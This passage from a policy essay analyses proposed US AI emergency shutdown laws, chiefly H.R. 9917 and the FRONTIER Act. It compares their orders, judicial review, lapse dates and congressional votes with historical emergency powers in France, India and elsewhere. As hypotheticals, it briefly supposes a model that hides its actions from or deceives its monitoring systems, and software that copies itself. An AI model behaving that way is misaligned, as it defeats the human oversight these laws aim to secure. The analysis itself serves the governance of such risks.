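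The exclusion for testing might not have protected OpenAI, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left that environment. The unreleased model is a bigger obstacle to an order, because the bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to others and earns money from it. The secretary might have to rewrite that definition first.

The secretary decides after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom has to agree. This is a better procedure than India's in June 1975, because officials outside the department would at least know about the order. India's cabinet first heard of the emergency the morning after it was proclaimed. But Yoon's meeting with his ministers in 2024 showed that consultation achieves little if nobody present can stop the decision.

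The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could require the company to do anything from slowing the system down to shutting it off completely. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get no direct access to the company's servers. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

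Congress has no vote on the order. The secretary must report the incident, the determination and the action taken, but the bill sets no deadline and does not require the secretary to publish the report. Congress would therefore be in much the same position as the French parliament in 1961, which could discuss de Gaulle's measures but not end them.

Judicial review is stronger. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order remains in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order itself, a kind of review that French judges in 1962 and the Indian Supreme Court in 1976 refused for the emergencies before them. The judges can test whether the order is "proportionate", much as the Conseil d'État asked in *Canal* whether limits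 on the rights of the defence were indispensable. However, the bill does not require the court to expedite its review, and an order that closed a company's main product for months could do most of its damage before a ruling.

The worst gap is in how an order ends. Suppose the secretary shuts down a model on 1 March because it has hidden its actions from a monitoring system. The company accepts that the order is justified and fixes the fault. By June it has good evidence that the model is safe. But the 48 hours ended on 3 March and the 60 days for going to court ended on 30 April, so the company has no way under the bill to argue that circumstances have changed. The order has no lapse date, and the secretary may lift it but has no express duty to do so.

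India's emergencies of 1962 and 1971 outlasted their wars by years under a rule like this, because they continued until someone decided to end them. A secretary would have even less reason to end a shutdown, because keeping a safe model switched off would annoy only one company and its customers, while releasing a dangerous one might bring blame for a catastrophe.

### Forty-five days without a court

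The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) meets several of these objections. An order must state the conditions for rescinding it, and the commerce secretary must rescind it once those conditions are met or the risk has passed. The developer can apply for rescission at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. The power also covers unreleased models that a company is still developing or uses only internally.

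Orders come in two stages. The secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, and can omit the usual notice if the danger leaves no time. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts. If the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the timetable could run as follows:

1. The developer has until 11 March to apply for a hearing. If it applies on the last day, the secretary has until 10 April to decide. An official chosen by the secretary may conduct the hearing, but the government must disclose the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
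2. The provisional order lapses by 15 April at the latest. The secretary cannot issue another one against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different.
3. If the secretary issues a final order on 10 April, the developer can go to the federal district court in Washington, which must expedite the case. The order lapses on 9 July.
4. The secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but must make a new written finding each time and publish it, with some redactions.

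The court cannot review the provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, except for claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse without a final one, no court can ever review it on ordinary legal grounds. A government could thus close a model for 45 days, perhaps during a competitor's launch or an election campaign, without having to defend the decision before a judge. Requiring a judge to hear the case within a week or so would be safer and would still let the secretary act first.

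The renewal rule shares a weakness with Hungary's, under which the people a deadline was meant to restrain could always extend it. But Hungary's government had to win a vote in a parliament it controlled, whereas the commerce secretary would have to produce facts that a court could examine. For a decision about one model, requiring a new finding that courts could review might be the stronger safeguard, if judges were willing to question the secretary's assessment. They could set aside an order that was "arbitrary" or "capricious", but American courts applying that standard often defer to agencies on technical matters.

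### Why Congress seldom ends an emergency

If members of Congress thought a shutdown order unjustified, they would have to pass a law against it, which the president could veto. Congress has been in this position for four decades under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which governs most emergencies that American presidents declare.

The act did not define an emergency. Presidents could still declare one to gain access to powers in other statutes, but they had to name the statutes they were using. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and the act required each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Originally, the two houses could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each and does not go to the president.

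In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could not change people's legal position by a resolution that the president had no chance to veto. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 had let Congress end an emergency by such a resolution, so in 1985 Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president who wants to keep an emergency can therefore do so unless two thirds of those voting in each house override his veto.

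Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border in February 2019 shows the effect. He declared it after Congress refused him the money he wanted for a wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate agreed 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans joining the Democrats. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House vote to override the veto fell 38 votes short of two thirds, at 248 to 181, and the emergency continued. A second attempt to end it that autumn also failed at the override vote.

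The annual lapse date has been no more effective, because the president renews the emergency himself. The one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 has remained in force for more than four decades. Congress did end the pandemic emergency in April 2023, through a resolution that Joe Biden signed, but he had planned to end it a month later anyway.

Designers of an AI emergency power could avoid this problem by making an order lapse unless Congress passed a joint resolution to continue it. *Chadha* would not prevent this, since the president would want to sign the resolution. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a 2019 bill to amend the 1976 law, would have ended emergencies after 30 days without such a resolution, but it did not pass.

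A vote to continue might restrain an American president more than it restrained Indira Gandhi, because the other party often controls at least one house. Democrats will control the House of Representatives from January 2027 while Trump is president. But an opposition majority might let a justified order lapse out of hostility or disorganisation. The law could therefore require a vote only for shutdowns lasting more than, say, 90 days, by which time officials should be able to explain the danger to Congress, in a closed session if necessary.

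### Where the analogy fails

A shutdown order is far narrower than the powers de Gaulle took in 1961, because it does not let anyone make general laws, replace judges or hold people without trial. Its direct target is usually a rich company with lawyers, which can complain to a court and the press as an Indian detainee in 1976 could not. These differences weaken the case for requiring a two-thirds vote before any order, as the Basic Law does for a state of defence.

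H.R. 9917 would nevertheless affect individual users as well as companies. An emergency order could require a company to suspend any account or user that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a further incident, or of a violation of law or of the system's terms of service. The order would have to be proportionate to the original incident. But the bill gives only the company an express right to go to court, and a company that wants good relations with the government may not sue on behalf of one customer.

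An AI emergency is also harder for outsiders to recognize. People in Seoul could see soldiers at the National Assembly in 2024, whereas the evidence that a model has deceived its monitors may consist of logs that only the developer has. H.R. 9917 gives the developer 15 days to report an incident. California's recommendations would cut the state's deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private auditors would assess the largest developers and have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. These audits would make the government less dependent on the developers' own accounts.

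Evidence held by the government raises the opposite problem. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release and used to publish assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that administration officials told the center to stop publishing while they carried out a June 2026 executive order. A nonprofit watchdog has since sued the administration for information about what the group calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for advanced models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. If only officials knew the test results, Congress and the courts would have to take their word about an emergency, much as Indian courts had to when section 16A hid the grounds for detention. It would help to let judges and a few members of Congress see unredacted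 results, even if the public could not.

Another difference is that a danger from AI may not pass. The putsch in Algiers ended when the generals gave up, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to do so next year. Switching it off also stops it from producing evidence about how it behaves in use. Officials might therefore lift a shutdown order only after new safeguards or further tests, and they could always ask for more. If a danger has become permanent, a permanent rule that legislators debate and pass is better than a shutdown order that an official renews every 90 days. But France's experience in 2017 suggests that emergency powers moved into ordinary law tend to stay there.

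Speed is the strongest reason to let an executive act alone. Software can copy itself or attack other computers much faster than a legislature can assemble, and even the Korean Assembly's two and a half hours would be slow by comparison. But a government order would also be slow if it followed consultation with two other officials and depended on an incident report due within 15 days. The first response will usually have to come from the company. This supports the duty in H.R. 9917 to keep a working shutdown capability, but it does little to justify omitting a later vote or a lapse date, since neither delays an order.

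If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or a thief has taken them, an order to shut the model down won't stop copies outside the developer's control. The FRONTIER Act would bind anyone who knew of the order and acted together with the developer, but probably not a stranger running a copy abroad.

A government that depends on an AI system may use its emergency powers too little, unlike the governments in the historical cases, which used too much power. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* describes the June 2026 executive order and a later national security memorandum, which encourage wider use of AI in defence and cybersecurity. A secretary might hesitate to shut down a model that helps guard federal networks. The FRONTIER Act also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from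 its definition of catastrophic risk, which might leave the secretary unable to act on the most sensitive uses.

Votes, courts and lapse dates restrain an executive's use of emergency powers but do not make a reluctant executive use them. California's report would let officials step in when a company refuses to contain its system, but it proposes nothing similar for when an official is reluctant to act. A possible remedy is to require the secretary to answer an auditor's warning in writing within a few days, with a copy to Congress. Governments could also keep a backup, and H.R. 9917 already asks the secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent services to an earlier version of the model or to another system.

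### The case for strong, fast powers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants governments to have strong emergency powers ready before an AI crisis. An official who learns during a fast-moving attack that no law lets the government order a shutdown can only ask the company for one. The company may have good reasons to refuse, such as revenue and the fear of losing customers to competitors. Rep. Lieu's office published a supporter's statement that no law guarantees companies can shut down a malfunctioning system. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that customers would trust AI more if developers could stop it, just as brakes let cars go fast.

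The most persuasive argument is Böckenförde's from 1978, that a government in serious danger will act whether or not the law provides for it. The June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share models with the government before release, and rejected mandatory licensing. Yet within two weeks the government had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the interruption as temporary. The United States had thus already had something close to a government shutdown of an AI model, under a law that was written for exports and exempts most such decisions from the usual judicial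 review of agency action.

The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making its emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) presents this rule as a main feature of the power. None of the French, Indian or German clauses had such a rule, and governments in all three countries turned to ordinary statutes with different safeguards. But the rule covers only action taken at least substantially on that ground, so an official who instead cited espionage or a military supplier's reliability might still use another law.

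The case for speed supports a power to act first, but not a power to act without limits. H.R. 9917 could include a lapse date, a right to apply for rescission and a vote on long shutdowns without slowing the first order. Its supporters might answer that every safeguard gives a reckless company something to litigate. This is a fair worry about automatic stays, which would suspend an order as soon as a company sued. But neither American bill provides for one, and California's proposal would also keep an order in force unless a judge intervened.

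### The case that they invite abuse

Critics doubt that officials would use the power well. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says a government shutdown is "very unlikely" to solve a cyber intrusion immediately and far more likely to be misused. He also fears that companies would only meet the official standard instead of competing on safety. Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

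The fear of misuse is better supported than the fear about competition, because it has a recent example. When Anthropic refused the Defense Department's demands about what its Claude models should be able to do, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. A federal court provisionally blocked these measures in March 2026 and ruled in August that they were "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment". The account by Gellis and Dark Helmet in *administrative procedure act*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, is openly hostile to Hegseth, but it quotes the ruling directly.

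Judicial review therefore worked in this case, which makes the FRONTIER Act's limits on it more worrying. The bill preserves claims that the emergency power itself, or the secretary's authority, violates the constitution. But if a company claimed that the secretary had used a valid power to punish it for its opinions, a court might decide that it had no jurisdiction for the first 45 days. H.R. 9917 is a cruder bill but safer on this point, because it has no such bar. Congress could improve the FRONTIER Act by adding a few words to let courts hear claims of retaliation at once.

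Critics of the bills should consider that Hegseth acted without an AI emergency power, as did the officials who restricted Anthropic's models in June. Defeating the bills would leave those older powers in place. A statute that defined the danger and required a finding that judges could test might make abuse harder if it replaced the other available powers. Replacing them may be difficult when several governments claim the same power. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity rule binds only federal officials, and the Act would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but not on shutdown orders. If California adopted its agencies' proposal, a model could be lawful under federal law but subject to a state shutdown order.

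California's report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such a cap would be a continuing restriction on research rather than a response to one incident. Legislators would do better to pass it as a separate rule with its own evidence and review date, because attaching it to an emergency power would let officials control a whole line of research through a procedure designed for a few dangerous days.
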